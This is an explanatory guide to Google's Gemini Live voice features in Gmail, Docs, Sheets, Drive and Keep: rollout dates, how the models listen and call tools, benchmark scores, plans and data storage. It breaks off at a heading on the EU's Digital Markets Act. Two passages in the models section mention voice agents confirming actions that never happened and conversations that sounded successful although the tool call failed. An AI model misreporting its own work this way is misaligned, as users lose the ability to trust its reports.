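# Working by voice in Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Drive and Keep with Google's Gemini Live

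## What Google released and which feature does what

Gemini Live is the spoken conversation mode of the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant. The user taps an icon, talks and hears an answer, and can interrupt or change the subject without starting again. In August and September 2026, Google tied spoken conversation much more closely to Google Workspace, its set of work apps, which includes Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Drive (file storage), Keep (notes), Calendar and Chat. Users can now ask aloud for a flight's gate number, which Gemini finds in their inbox, or talk through a half-formed idea and get a draft. Workspace has more than 4 billion users, according to *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026), but most of the voice features need a paid plan.

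Some of the new features run inside the Gemini app, where one conversation can move between email, calendar and documents. The others, Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live, each run inside the Workspace app they are named after. The names are easy to mix up, but Gemini Live can archive or delete an email, while Google has described Gmail Live only as a way to get information from one's email.

### Dictation and voice assistants

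Dictation software types what a person says, while a voice assistant works out what the speaker wants and acts on it. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (2026) gives an example from Keep Live. If a user who already has a grocery list mentions needing to remember bananas, Keep Live adds bananas to that list. A dictation tool would type the whole remark at the cursor. Likewise, if a user asks for "ingredients for pesto pasta" on a shopping list, Keep Live should supply the ingredients rather than type those four words, as dictation would.

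Dictation software and voice assistants also make different kinds of mistakes. Dictation software may write the wrong word, which the speaker can check against what they said. An assistant can recognize every word correctly and still pick the wrong list or answer from the wrong email. TechRadar's *You can now talk to Gemini directly in your Google Docs* called the new features much more than dictation, but said only that the models "should be able to" interpret what users intend and retrieve the right information.

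Google also improved its speech recognition in the same weeks. Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) reports that on 26 August Google began rolling out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a speech-to-text model, to everyone who uses Gemini Live, Docs, Keep, Gmail or Gboard (Google's phone keyboard). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) advertises the model's output as "polished" and "context-aware", so transcription now overlaps more with interpretation. But a transcription model only produces text, so searching an inbox or choosing which note to change still requires an assistant.

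People could already ask Gemini to create a document, but they had to type a precise prompt first, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026). With Docs Live, they can say whatever is on their mind, in any order, and the software organizes it.

### From the May preview to the September releases

Google previewed the voice features for Gmail, Docs and Keep on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, and said paying subscribers would get them that summer. On the same day, Kim introduced Spark, an AI agent in the Gemini app that carries out tasks for the user. Spark was then separate from the Workspace voice features, and Kim's description of it did not mention voice.

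Gmail Live reached its first outside users in June. On 29 June, Li (2026) described it in *Gmail Live now in testing on Android and iOS* as a version of Gemini Live optimised for email, still labelled "Beta". It suggested questions about travel dates and recent orders, and answered both aloud and in writing. A day later, Android Authority's *Google's chatty Keep Live and Gmail Live interfaces make first appearance* (2026) also covered the first sighting of Keep Live.

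The Gemini app's turn came on 26 August. Gemini Live had until then been mostly something to talk with. When it arrived on business accounts, for instance, Google's suggested uses were brainstorming a marketing campaign, exploring questions for a research paper and practising aloud, as listed in 9to5Google's *Gemini Live rolling out to Google Workspace accounts*. The August update gave it work to do. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, announced four additions:

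- Spoken access to Spark, which can run multi-step jobs in the background over days or weeks.
- A spoken Daily Brief, a summary of the user's day that Gemini builds from Gmail and Calendar.
- Inbox management, meaning that the user can search, summarise, star, archive or delete messages by voice.
- Personal Intelligence, a setting that lets Gemini draw on past conversations and on connected Google apps.

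The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026) points out that Spark and Daily Brief had already arrived at I/O in May, and that the new part was reaching them by voice within one unbroken conversation. Someone who already typed jobs for Spark therefore gained an easier way to start them rather than a new agent. Joshi did present the inbox commands as a new feature, and they let users change the contents of a mailbox by speaking.

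Joshi supported the case for voice by saying that 63% of users talk to Gemini out loud. Google repeated the figure on 1 September in slightly different words, alongside the news that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, and added that more people were now "voice only" users. The figure is good evidence that speaking to Gemini is common but weak evidence about office work, because Google did not report how often these people speak or what they ask for. Someone who once asked about the weather may count the same as someone who talks to Gemini all day. Google also did not say whether the 63% hold conversations in Gemini Live or speak single prompts into the app. Google published the figure on the day it announced the update, so the figure cannot show whether people adopted voice for sorting email or starting Spark jobs.

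Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live launched together on 3 September and rolled out over that week. *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (Kim, 2026) illustrated Gmail Live with the same two questions as in May, one about a flight's gate number and one about events at a child's school. The feature's announced purpose was still search. Engadget's *Google rolls out AI-powered voice capabilities for Gmail, Docs and Keep* noted that the launch took the features out of beta. It also gave an example of a follow-up question. After asking when a child's next school event is, a parent can ask whether "he" needs to bring anything for the field trip.

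Google released two new models for live spoken dialogue on 15 September, which Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, called the company's most advanced yet. The Extended Thinking model is for harder tasks with several steps. Google DeepMind's product page, *Live dialogue*, lists both as generally available and presents them as successors to Gemini 3.1. The models can power voice features, but their release did not add a new one to Gmail or Docs. Kim had attributed the three Workspace modes to "Gemini Audio models" without giving a version, so the launch dates do not show which model Gmail Live uses.

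Business customers had to wait longer for the three Workspace modes, which Google had promised them "soon". Mehta (2026) reported in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Google began bringing Gmail Live to paid Workspace accounts in the United States in October. The same rollout included AI Inbox, which summarises important emails on screen. It is easy to confuse with Gmail Live because people can use both to find out what is in their inbox. Mehta did not report a similar expansion of Docs Live or Keep Live.

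### Which voice feature reaches which app

The table below lists the voice features that Google and early reports have described for each of the five apps. If an app has two, each has its own row.

| App | Voice feature | What the user can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Gmail Live, inside the Gmail app | Ask questions and follow-up questions about the inbox; read a transcript and open the source emails | Kim; 9to5Google |
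| Gmail | Gemini Live, inside the Gemini app | Search, summarise, star, archive or delete messages; hear Gmail updates in the Daily Brief; have Spark turn emailed invitations into calendar events | Joshi |
| Docs | Docs Live, inside the Docs app | Talk a first draft into shape, with details from Gmail, Drive, Chat and the web if the user permits it | Kim |
| Docs | Gemini Live, through Spark | Turn spoken ideas into an outline; use recipes saved in Docs for a grocery list | Joshi |
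| Sheets | Gemini Live, through Spark (no Live mode of its own) | Include spreadsheets in a longer job | Joshi |
| Drive | Gemini Live, through Spark (no Live mode of its own) | Include stored files in a longer job | Joshi |
| Drive | Docs Live, as a source of information | Bring details from stored files into a draft | Kim |
| Keep | Keep Live, inside the Keep app | Create notes and lists, add to existing ones, check off items | 9to5Google |

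Google did not announce a "Sheets Live" or "Drive Live", so neither app has an announced counterpart to the Live button in Gmail. To work with Sheets or Drive by voice, a user opens Gemini Live and describes a job for Spark. The full headline of the TechRadar article could mislead readers because it includes Drive among the apps in which people can now talk to Gemini directly, whereas Google's launch post named Gmail, Docs and Keep.

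Spark's abilities in Sheets and Drive are also less clear than the table suggests. Joshi said Spark works in both apps, but the two examples for Spark were an outline in Docs and a weekly meal plan with a grocery list, neither of which involves a spreadsheet. Joshi did not explain whether Spark can, for example, build a budget from a spoken description or correct a formula in an existing sheet. The announcement also did not cover moving, renaming or deleting files in Drive. It would be safer to try such tasks on a copy first.

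With the user's permission, Docs Live can look up details in files stored in Drive and add them to the document under discussion. For example, someone drafting a proposal could ask it to take the dates from last year's version. Users can't organize their Drive files with it.

In Gmail, the choice depends mostly on whether the user wants to find information or change something. Gmail Live suits looking up a single fact, and it links to the original emails so the user can quickly check the answer. Gemini Live is the better fit for clearing out a morning's newsletters, because Google announced archiving and deleting commands for it but doesn't mention them in its description of Gmail Live. People who can't talk where they are can instead type questions in ordinary language into the "Ask Gmail" search bar, as Li noted.

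In Docs, both Docs Live and Spark can start from the same rambling monologue. Docs Live shows a recap of the information before it generates the document, according to 9to5Google, and the user can ask for additions or a different format. Spark works on the monologue while the user is away, so an outline is ready when they sit down. Docs Live seems better when the user is still deciding what to say, since they can correct a misunderstanding before Docs Live writes a page of text based on it.

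Keep Live, which launched on Android only, puts a spoken shopping list into Keep. Gemini Live can also produce a grocery list through Spark, but Joshi did not specify where that list ends up, and Keep is not among the apps named for Spark. A list requested in the Gemini app may therefore not appear in Keep, even if a household shares its shopping list there.

Joshi said people never need to work out which tool a task requires. In the example, someone making coffee asks what the day looks like, hears about the morning's schedule and some school newsletters, and then asks Gemini to turn the invitations in their email into calendar events with driving times. Gemini passes that last request to Spark without the user naming it. This saves the user from choosing among the tools inside the Gemini app, but it doesn't help someone who taps the Live icon in Gmail and expects to delete what they have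 just heard summarised.

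## How the voice models listen, reason and act

To delete an email, a voice model has to send a tool call, which is a request to other software, and Gmail then does the deleting. A voice feature's abilities therefore depend on the tools Google has connected to it as well as on how well the model understands speech. A better model in Gmail Live could not delete messages unless Google also gave it a tool for deleting them.

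### One spoken question, step by step

Suppose a parent asks Gmail Live when the school field trip is and whether their daughter needs a packed lunch. The best public guide to how the system handles such a question is Google's documentation for the Live API, which lets outside developers use the same family of voice models. Gmail Live probably follows the same main steps, though the details may differ.

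The phone first sends the sound to the model as a continuous stream. The connection stays open and preserves the state of the conversation, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*. The parent can then ask "what time does the bus leave?" without mentioning the trip again.

Next, the system has to work out when the parent has finished speaking. It uses voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence and other sounds. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* explains that developers can set how sensitive the detection is and how many milliseconds of silence end a turn. If that limit is short, the model may cut in while the parent is trying to remember a teacher's name, but a long limit delays every reply. If the parent interrupts Gemini with "no, the other school", it should stop and deal with the correction, but it should keep talking through a murmured "mm-hmm".

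Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, plays voice models recordings of pauses, finished turns, interruptions and murmurs, and counts how often they respond properly. In its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, Gemini 3.8 Live scores 96.1% on this test and Extended Thinking scores 91.9%. Their predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, scores 74.3% at its high reasoning setting. Users of the newer models should therefore have to repeat themselves less often, but the test does not measure whether a model can find the right email.

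Once the parent has finished speaking, the model interprets the request and chooses a tool. Here it would probably call an inbox search and supply the search terms itself. Gmail runs the search and returns the matching messages. The model then picks out the date and the lunch instructions and speaks the answer.

A mistake at any of these steps can still produce a fluent, confident reply. If the search returns last year's permission slip, for example, the model might read out last year's date. OpenAI, which makes the rival GPT-Live voice models, advises developers to trace a request from what the user meant to which tools ran, what changed in the app and what the agent told the user. A transcript of the conversation is not enough, because an agent can confirm an action that never happened.

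### Direct speech models and transcription chains

Google's live models take in sound and produce sound directly. Voice assistants can also work as a chain of separate programs, where one transcribes the speech, a text model writes an answer, and a third program reads the answer aloud.

A plain transcript leaves out tone and emphasis. "Did *Anna* reply?" and "Did Anna *reply*?" have the same transcript, although the first speaker may be wondering who replied and the second whether Anna did anything at all. A chain of programs also adds waiting time, because each program needs output from the one before it. But developers can read the text that passes between the programs and choose any text model for the middle step.

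*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five direct or speech-based systems with one chain. The tasks needed several tool calls in a row, and the systems heard them in recordings of real people who hesitated, corrected themselves or stumbled in other ways. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, with a delay of 4.25 seconds compared with 10.12 for the chain. But Gemini took its turn in only 78.0% of cases, while the chain always did. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime was the most accurate, but it completed only 60% of the tasks at the first attempt.

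All the systems had trouble with self-corrections. Someone sorting email might say, "Archive everything from Dana, no, from Dan." A model that acts on the first name will archive the wrong messages even if it heard every word. The study came out in April, before Gemini 3.8 Live, so the newer models may handle corrections better. Stopping to restate the whole command is still safer than correcting it halfway through.

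Direct models are not always better at finishing a task, either. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants tried the same task with two systems without knowing which was which. A chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of the tasks that required tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at its minimal reasoning setting, completed 74.6%, but it was the system participants most liked talking to. Some conversations sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed.

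Gemini 3.8 Live is a direct model, and Google Cloud lists transcription among its features. The transcript in Gmail Live therefore doesn't mean that Gmail Live works as a chain.

### What Google changed in Gemini 3.8 Live

Google's September models can reason while they speak. A model that reasons before it speaks leaves the user waiting in silence. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.96 seconds to make its first sound at the minimal reasoning setting and 2.99 seconds at the high one. Extended Thinking took 1.35 seconds at its high setting. Google DeepMind says it can also describe its progress aloud.

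This would help most with questions that involve several emails. If five friends have each replied with the evenings they are free, finding a date that suits everyone means comparing all five messages, and Extended Thinking could start talking while it does so. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the models can also open with a phrase such as "let me check that". The phrase makes the wait feel shorter, but it does not prove that a search has started.

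Tool calls can now also run in the background. With the older, sequential calls, the model does not start its reply until the tool has returned a result. With background calls, it can keep talking and listening while the tool runs. Someone could ask for a hotel confirmation and, while Gmail is searching, ask about the morning's first meeting. When a result comes back, developers can have the model interrupt itself to report it, wait for a gap in the conversation, or take it in silently and use it later.

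Background calls could cause some confusion in a fast conversation. A user who has asked about both a hotel and a meeting and then hears "it's at three" may not know which one Gemini means. Asking "what is at three?" would settle it. Background calls are separate from the longer jobs that users give to Spark.

Wheatley also mentioned near real-time vision, meaning the models can use images from a camera during a conversation. The Live API processes video as one still image per second, which is fast enough for reading a sheet of paper. A parent using Gemini Live could hold a printed school notice up to the camera and ask whether its date matches the one in their email. Google's examples for Gmail Live involved only spoken questions, so people should not expect to do this inside Gmail.

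The models understand and speak 97 languages, detect which one the user is speaking and can switch mid-conversation. Someone could ask in Polish about an email written in English and hear the answer in Polish. Google may offer a particular feature in fewer languages than the models support.

Google DeepMind also advertises reliable handling of phone numbers, order numbers and email addresses, a less prominent improvement that may matter just as much for email. If the model gets one character of an order number wrong, a search can come back empty, and the user may conclude that the email does not exist.

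### Which model runs which feature

As of early December 2026, Gemini Live in the Gemini app is moving to a newer model, Gemini 4 Live. Gmail Live and Keep Live most likely still use Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. The model behind Docs Live is uncertain.

The best evidence for which model Gmail and Keep use is the headline of an article from 15 September, the day Google announced the two 3.8 models. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) identifies the more powerful of the two. The headline doesn't mention Docs, although Docs Live may well use the same model.

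Google also did not say in its September announcement which model the three in-app modes used when they launched twelve days earlier. They may have started on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, released in March, and then switched. Google may equally have been using a 3.8 model before announcing it. People who tried Gmail Live in its first days may therefore have used a different model from today's.

Google announced the successor, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presented it as offering faster audio. It makes its first sound after 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the time Gemini 3.8 Live takes, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026). McNeal's list of places where people can use it includes the Gemini app, Search Live (Google's spoken search) and Samsung's smart glasses, but not Gmail, Docs or Keep.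 Someone who asks the same question in Gemini Live and in Gmail Live may therefore get answers from different generations of model.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Google published four main scores for Extended Thinking in September: 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, 68.6% on τ-Voice, 35.1% on τ-Voice-banking and 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Quality Index. The first three come from individual tests, while the index combines several results. The tests differ so much in difficulty that the same model can get a nearly perfect score on one and fail most of another.

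Big Bench Audio has 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced it to test whether models reason less well when they work directly with speech. The model might have to count the fruits in a list of objects, or work out whether someone who follows a set of directions ends up where they started. Other questions involve logical arguments and chains of people who accuse each other of lying. A second AI model compares each answer with the official one and marks it right or wrong.

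Extended Thinking scored 97.7%, getting about 977 questions right. The test involves no tools or search, and each question contains everything the model needs. A high score shows that the model can follow a complicated spoken question, but not that it can find the email with the answer. Several rivals score above 99%, so the test no longer separates the best models well.

τ-Voice is closer to office work because the model has to get something done. The test's creators introduced it in *τ-Voice* (2026) with 278 customer service tasks. The model plays a support agent for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a simulated customer calls with a problem, such as a flight they want to change. The model has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. It passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. A friendly conversation earns nothing if the model books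 the wrong flight.

When the test came out in March, voice agents completed 31 to 51% of the tasks in clean audio and 26 to 38% with background noise and varied accents. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Within months, voice models had closed part of that gap, with Extended Thinking reaching 68.6%.

Gemini 4 Live has since scored 79.6%, but on version 2.0 of τ-Voice. The new version has 150 tasks and a different simulated caller, and its scores are not comparable with those from version 1.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The 68.6% appears to come from version 1.0, because Artificial Analysis listed that score before its leaderboard mentioned the new version.

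The banking score, 35.1%, seems to come from a test that Artificial Analysis calls τ-Banking. The model has to answer customers of a fictional bank by searching 698 documents for the relevant rules, and then make the right changes to their accounts. Each model tries each of the 97 tasks once, so Extended Thinking's score corresponds to 34 completed tasks. This is the most worrying of the four results for email users, because finding the right document among hundreds is much like finding the right message in an inbox.

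The index score of 82.6 is the average of four equally weighted parts: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and two measures from the Speech Agent Arena. The Arena measures are how much people liked talking to the model and how often it made the correct final tool call, for example to book a dental appointment. Artificial Analysis (2026) first built the index from three tests in June, so scores from early summer do not belong in the same ranking.

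Extended Thinking set a record on the index when it launched, but other models have since passed it. The table shows Artificial Analysis' leaderboard shortly before the release of Gemini 4 Live. "Task success" is the share of tasks completed with human participants, and the last column gives the delay before the model's first sound.

| Model | Index | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Task success | Delay |
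|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 89.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 92.9% | 0.80 s |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 87.1 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 92.3% | 0.61 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 86.9 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 83.2 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1.34 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 82.6 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 89.1% | 1.35 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 74.5 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 93.2% | 1.18 s |

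The two Gemini models' results show why the index alone is a poor guide to everyday use. Extended Thinking completed more than twice as many τ-Voice tasks as the standard model. But with human participants in the Arena, the standard model completed slightly more tasks, and people preferred talking to it. The Arena's tasks are mostly short errands, while τ-Voice tasks require the model to apply company rules over a long call. Looking up a gate number is more like an Arena task, so extra reasoning may add little.

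### From customer service to an inbox

These results carry over best to requests with one correct outcome. If a user asks Gemini Live to archive every message from one shop, anyone can check afterwards whether it archived exactly those messages. τ-Voice scores its tasks in much the same way. A summary of a week's email, however, has no single correct version, and a model can omit the one important message without getting any fact wrong.

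An inbox is also messier than a bank's rulebook. It may contain three versions of the same invitation, a cancellation with a vague subject line and a joke that looks like a plan, and the model has to identify which message is current. But a request to Gmail Live is often much simpler than a τ-Voice call. The 68.6% does not mean that Gmail Live will get about a third of questions wrong.

The scores also don't cover everything Google adds around the model. Testers give each model a fixed set of tools, while Gmail Live uses Google's own search and instructions. Good search could make up for some of the model's weaknesses, but if the search misses the right email, even the best model can't use it. Artificial Analysis tested Extended Thinking at its high reasoning setting, and Google may use a lower one in Gmail to save time or money.

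*DuplexWorld* (2026) similarly argues that earlier voice benchmarks covered many fields but did not assess whether voice agents fit into daily life. Its 156 scenarios cover navigation and five business settings.

The scores are least useful for Docs Live, because none of the tests Artificial Analysis describes involves drafting a document from rambling thoughts. A model could change every airline booking correctly and still draft a proposal with its main point on the second page.

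## Choosing a plan, connecting apps and controlling stored data

The type of account determines which apps Gemini Live can connect to. A personal account lets it connect to Gmail and the other Workspace apps. It can connect only to Calendar, Keep and Tasks from a work or school account, according to Google's help page *Talk naturally with Gemini Live*. An office worker therefore can't use Gemini Live to clear out a work inbox, but may be able to search it with Gmail Live. Google also requires users of Gemini inside the Workspace apps to be 18 or over.

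### Plans, devices and countries

Google's three AI plans for individuals, from cheapest to most expensive, are Plus, Pro and Ultra. Prices vary by country and are listed on the subscription page. Plus is enough for Gmail Live and Keep Live, but Docs Live needs Pro, as Kim announced at launch. Chrome Unboxed reported that Keep Live also needs Pro, but this contradicts Google's own post and is probably a mistake.

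Some of the new features in the Gemini app are free. The technology news site Thurrott (2026) reported that Google was giving inbox management and Personal Intelligence to all Gemini Live users worldwide. Daily Brief required a Plus plan and Spark a Pro plan, and Google offered both only in the United States. Google's announcement named no countries, as The Next Web pointed out, so subscribers elsewhere could have expected features they could not get. Google may have added countries since August.

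The table shows the requirements for personal accounts at launch. The devices and languages for the three in-app modes come from Android Authority.

| Feature | Cheapest plan | Device | Country and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail Live | AI Plus | Android, iOS | Worldwide, in English |
| Docs Live | AI Pro | Android, iOS | Worldwide, in English |
| Keep Live | AI Plus | Android only | Worldwide, in English |
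| Inbox management in Gemini Live | None | Gemini mobile app | Worldwide |
| Personal Intelligence in Gemini Live | None | Gemini mobile app | Worldwide, but see below |
| Daily Brief in Gemini Live | AI Plus | Gemini mobile app | United States |
| Spark in Gemini Live | AI Pro | Gemini mobile app | United States |

People don't need to pay to search their email by voice, because they can ask Gemini Live instead of Gmail Live. Someone who mainly wants to talk through first drafts needs Pro. An iPhone owner gains nothing from Keep Live on any plan.

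Google's statements conflict on whether Gmail Live is available outside the United States. In September it was available in English globally. But a Google post from 15 October, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes*, limits it to users in the United States whose language is American English. That limit may apply only to businesses, since the post announced the launch for them, but its list of eligible plans also includes the consumer ones. The simplest way to check for access is to look for the Live icon in the Gmail app's search bar.

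Gmail Live has at least been out of beta since September, as Engadget reported.

Subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan may first have to turn on "smart features", which Google leaves off by default there. These features let Google use the content of emails and files to personalise the Workspace apps, and Gemini in those apps depends on them. The two smart feature settings are in Gmail on a computer, under "See all settings" and then "General". One covers Gmail, Chat and Meet, and the other covers Workspace as a whole, including Gemini.

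That may still not be enough, because when Google extended AI-written answers in Gmail's search bar to more countries in September, it excluded personal accounts in these same places. Those answers are a typed feature, and Gmail Live may follow different rules. Still, anyone there who wants a plan only for Gmail Live should check that the feature is available before paying.

### Business accounts and what administrators control

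By the end of November, Google had brought two of the three in-app modes to business customers.

Gmail Live began rolling out on 15 October and could take up to 15 days to reach everyone. Docs Live followed on 21 October, according to the Google post in Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes*. Google's weekly recaps from 25 September to 27 November, collected in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes*, include no business launch for Keep Live. But Keep is one of the three apps that Gemini Live can reach from a work account, so employees may be able to add notes by voice through Gemini Live.

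Which Live features are available also depends on the company's Workspace edition. Gmail Live comes with Business Starter, the lowest of the Business editions, but Docs Live requires Business Standard or higher. The same split applies to the Enterprise editions. Someone on Business Starter could ask Gmail Live what a client wanted but couldn't use Docs Live to draft the reply.

Gmail Live and Docs Live are on by default, so staff may find them before an administrator has decided whether to allow them. Gmail Live follows the organisation's existing settings for Gemini and smart features. Docs Live is available to anyone who has Gemini in Docs, and an administrator can switch that off.

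When Google (2025) brought Gemini Live to work accounts, the voice mode came with the Gemini app, and administrators had no separate switch for it. They do have to enable Calendar, Keep or Tasks before employees can use those apps by voice.

### Connecting apps and managing what Gemini remembers

On a personal account, the user has to connect Gmail before Gemini Live can search it. Each app has its own switch in the Gemini mobile app, under Menu, Settings, "Personal intelligence" and then "Connected apps". Gemini Live uses the same permissions as typed chats, so people who have already connected Gmail don't need to do it again. If someone asks about an app that isn't connected, they have to connect it and then repeat the question.

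The Google Workspace connection also requires the "Keep activity" setting to be on. This setting, which is unrelated to the Keep app, controls whether Google saves a person's Gemini chats and uses them to improve its services. Some phone functions, such as calls and messages, still work when it is off. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying questions and answers, turning the setting back on restores access to every app the user had connected before, so anyone who has since changed their mind about an app may want to check the list again.

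Users can also decide how often Gemini asks before it acts. The choices are "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". "Allow once" is sensible for a first attempt at sorting email because it gives the user a chance to stop a misunderstood command.

Connecting an app lets Gemini look something up when asked. With Personal Intelligence, Gemini can also use that information when answering other questions. Google named Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search as the apps for this feature. For example, if a parent once mentioned that their son is allergic to nuts, Gemini might take that into account when they later ask for snack ideas. Google warns that Gemini can draw on sensitive information from earlier chats in this way.

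Sources disagree on who can use personalisation in Gemini Live. Thurrott reported a worldwide release, but Google's help page limits it to English in the United States. Google also warns there that updates arrive gradually, so the page may be out of date or the release may be incomplete. A user whose settings have no "Personal intelligence" entry probably doesn't have the feature yet.

Eligible users can see what Gemini has stored by asking "What do you know about me?" or opening the memory summary in the settings. They can correct or delete individual details there, or turn the summary off. The Memory switch, which controls whether Gemini uses past chats, is in the same menu as the connected apps. Users can discuss something they don't want mentioned later, such as a surprise party, in a temporary chat, which Gemini doesn't remember.

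If a user deletes source information, such as an email, Gemini's answers may still reflect it for some days. Disconnecting Gmail stops new lookups but doesn't delete what earlier chats contain. To stop Gemini from using a past chat, the user has to delete that chat. Google separately stores explicit instructions, such as a request to always use metric units, until the user removes them.

### Where Google keeps the conversation

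Google applies one set of data rules to the Gemini app and another to Gemini inside the Workspace apps. The table compares them for personal accounts, except where it mentions work accounts.

| | Gemini app, including Gemini Live | Gemini inside Workspace apps |
|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | Gemini Apps activity | A separate history in each app |
| Automatic deletion | After 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 months, or never | The user can choose 3, 18 or 36 months, or manual deletion only; work accounts keep history indefinitely by default |
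| Training of AI models | Transcripts are used while "Keep activity" is on; audio and video only if the user agrees | Google doesn't use the content without permission |
| Human review | Reviewers read some chats and Google keeps those for up to three years | Google's list of data commitments mentions none |

While "Keep activity" is on in the Gemini app, Google uses transcripts of Live chats to improve its services, which includes training AI models. It uses the audio only if the user ticks a separate box under "Activity" in the Gemini settings. People who have refused to share recordings may therefore not realize that Google still uses their transcripts for training.

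The transcripts can include speech recorded by accident when Gemini mistakes another sound for "Hey Google" and starts listening. Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce accidental activations. It also asks users to get permission before they record other people in a Live chat.

To delete a conversation, the user opens gemini.google.com and goes to "Activity". Deleting it doesn't remove copies that reviewers have already read, which Google keeps for up to three years. Google separates these copies from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a transcript may still contain a name or address that someone said aloud. It is therefore safer to leave out a confidential detail than to delete it later.

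Turning off "Keep activity" stops Google from using future chats for training, but Google still stores them for 72 hours and may have people review them for safety. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini Live from Gmail and makes Spark unavailable, so people who want to manage their inbox through Gemini Live have to leave the setting on and accept the rules for saved activity.

Users can easily miss that reporting a bad answer also sends Google up to 24 hours of their recent chats, even with "Keep activity" off. This includes any files or data from connected apps in those chats. Google can use this material to improve its models, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. Users may want to consider what else they discussed that day before reporting an answer.

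Spark can use a remote browser, which keeps the cookies that hold a user's logins, and a remote computer, which saves files and code from its jobs. Deleting Gemini Apps activity doesn't remove this data, so the user has to clear it in the Task settings. Clearing the browser data also signs Spark out of every website. By October, Google's privacy pages were calling the feature "Tasks in Gemini (formerly known as Spark)", so users may not find the old name in their settings.

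Google makes a stronger promise about Gemini inside the Workspace apps, where it does not use people's Workspace content to train Gemini or other generative AI models, according to its page *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. The full list of apps also includes Vids and Pics, but not Keep. A broader promise on the same page covers Workspace data in general, which probably includes notes made with Keep Live. Google can still use data to improve the smart features, such as the suggestions people see as they type.

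Users can find this history on a computer by clicking "Ask Gemini" in Gmail or Docs, then "More options". Each app shows only its own conversations, which users can rename or delete one by one. Google's *Find & manage your Gemini in Workspace conversation history* lists Docs, Drive, Gmail, Sheets and Slides, but does not explain whether the history includes spoken sessions in Gmail Live or Docs Live. Anyone concerned about a session can check for it afterwards.

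Google also promises not to store prompts or answers in the Workspace apps without permission. That seems to conflict with the default for work accounts, where Google keeps conversation history indefinitely unless someone deletes it. When Google (2026) introduced the history, it let administrators set automatic deletion and decide whether employees could delete conversations themselves. Colleagues who share a document can't see each other's conversations with Gemini.

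Since October, workplace administrators have been able to export employees' Gemini conversations in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps through Google Vault, a tool for keeping and searching company records. They can't recover conversations that an employee has deleted, according to Google's help page on conversation history. Employees should still assume that their employer could read a question they ask Gemini in a work document.

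Work accounts may have different data terms from personal ones in the Gemini app. Employees can't use the usual activity page to change how long Google keeps their chats, and administrators decide whether employees can delete chats or use temporary ones.

### One question under different rules

Suppose a patient uses a personal account to ask Gemini Live what time their clinic appointment is on Friday, and the answer is in an email. The transcript goes into their Gemini Apps activity. Google keeps it for 18 months by default and may use it to train models, and a reviewer might read it. The transcript could include the clinic's name even if the patient never said it, because it includes Gemini's answer.

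If they ask Gmail Live the same question, the Workspace rules should apply, under which Google doesn't use the email's content to train its generative models. For medical or legal matters, Gmail Live is the better choice for anyone who has it. People without a paid plan can type a search in Gmail instead.

The choice of route matters because Google's promise about Workspace data has an exception for personal accounts. If a user shares Gmail data with the Gemini app for Personal Intelligence, the app's terms apply to that data, and Google may use it for training. Both the Workspace promise and the Gemini app's terms can therefore apply to the same email.

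An employee asking from a work account has fewer options. Gemini Live can't search the work inbox, though it might find the appointment in Google Calendar. Gmail Live can search the inbox if the company has it, but the employer's rules on stored conversations may apply. It is better to keep a private appointment in a personal account.

Deleting a conversation from the history in Gmail doesn't delete it from the activity in the Gemini app, or vice versa. Someone who asked both Gmail Live and Gemini Live about the appointment would have to check both places. Neither deletion removes the clinic's email from the inbox.

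### The EU's Digital Markets Act

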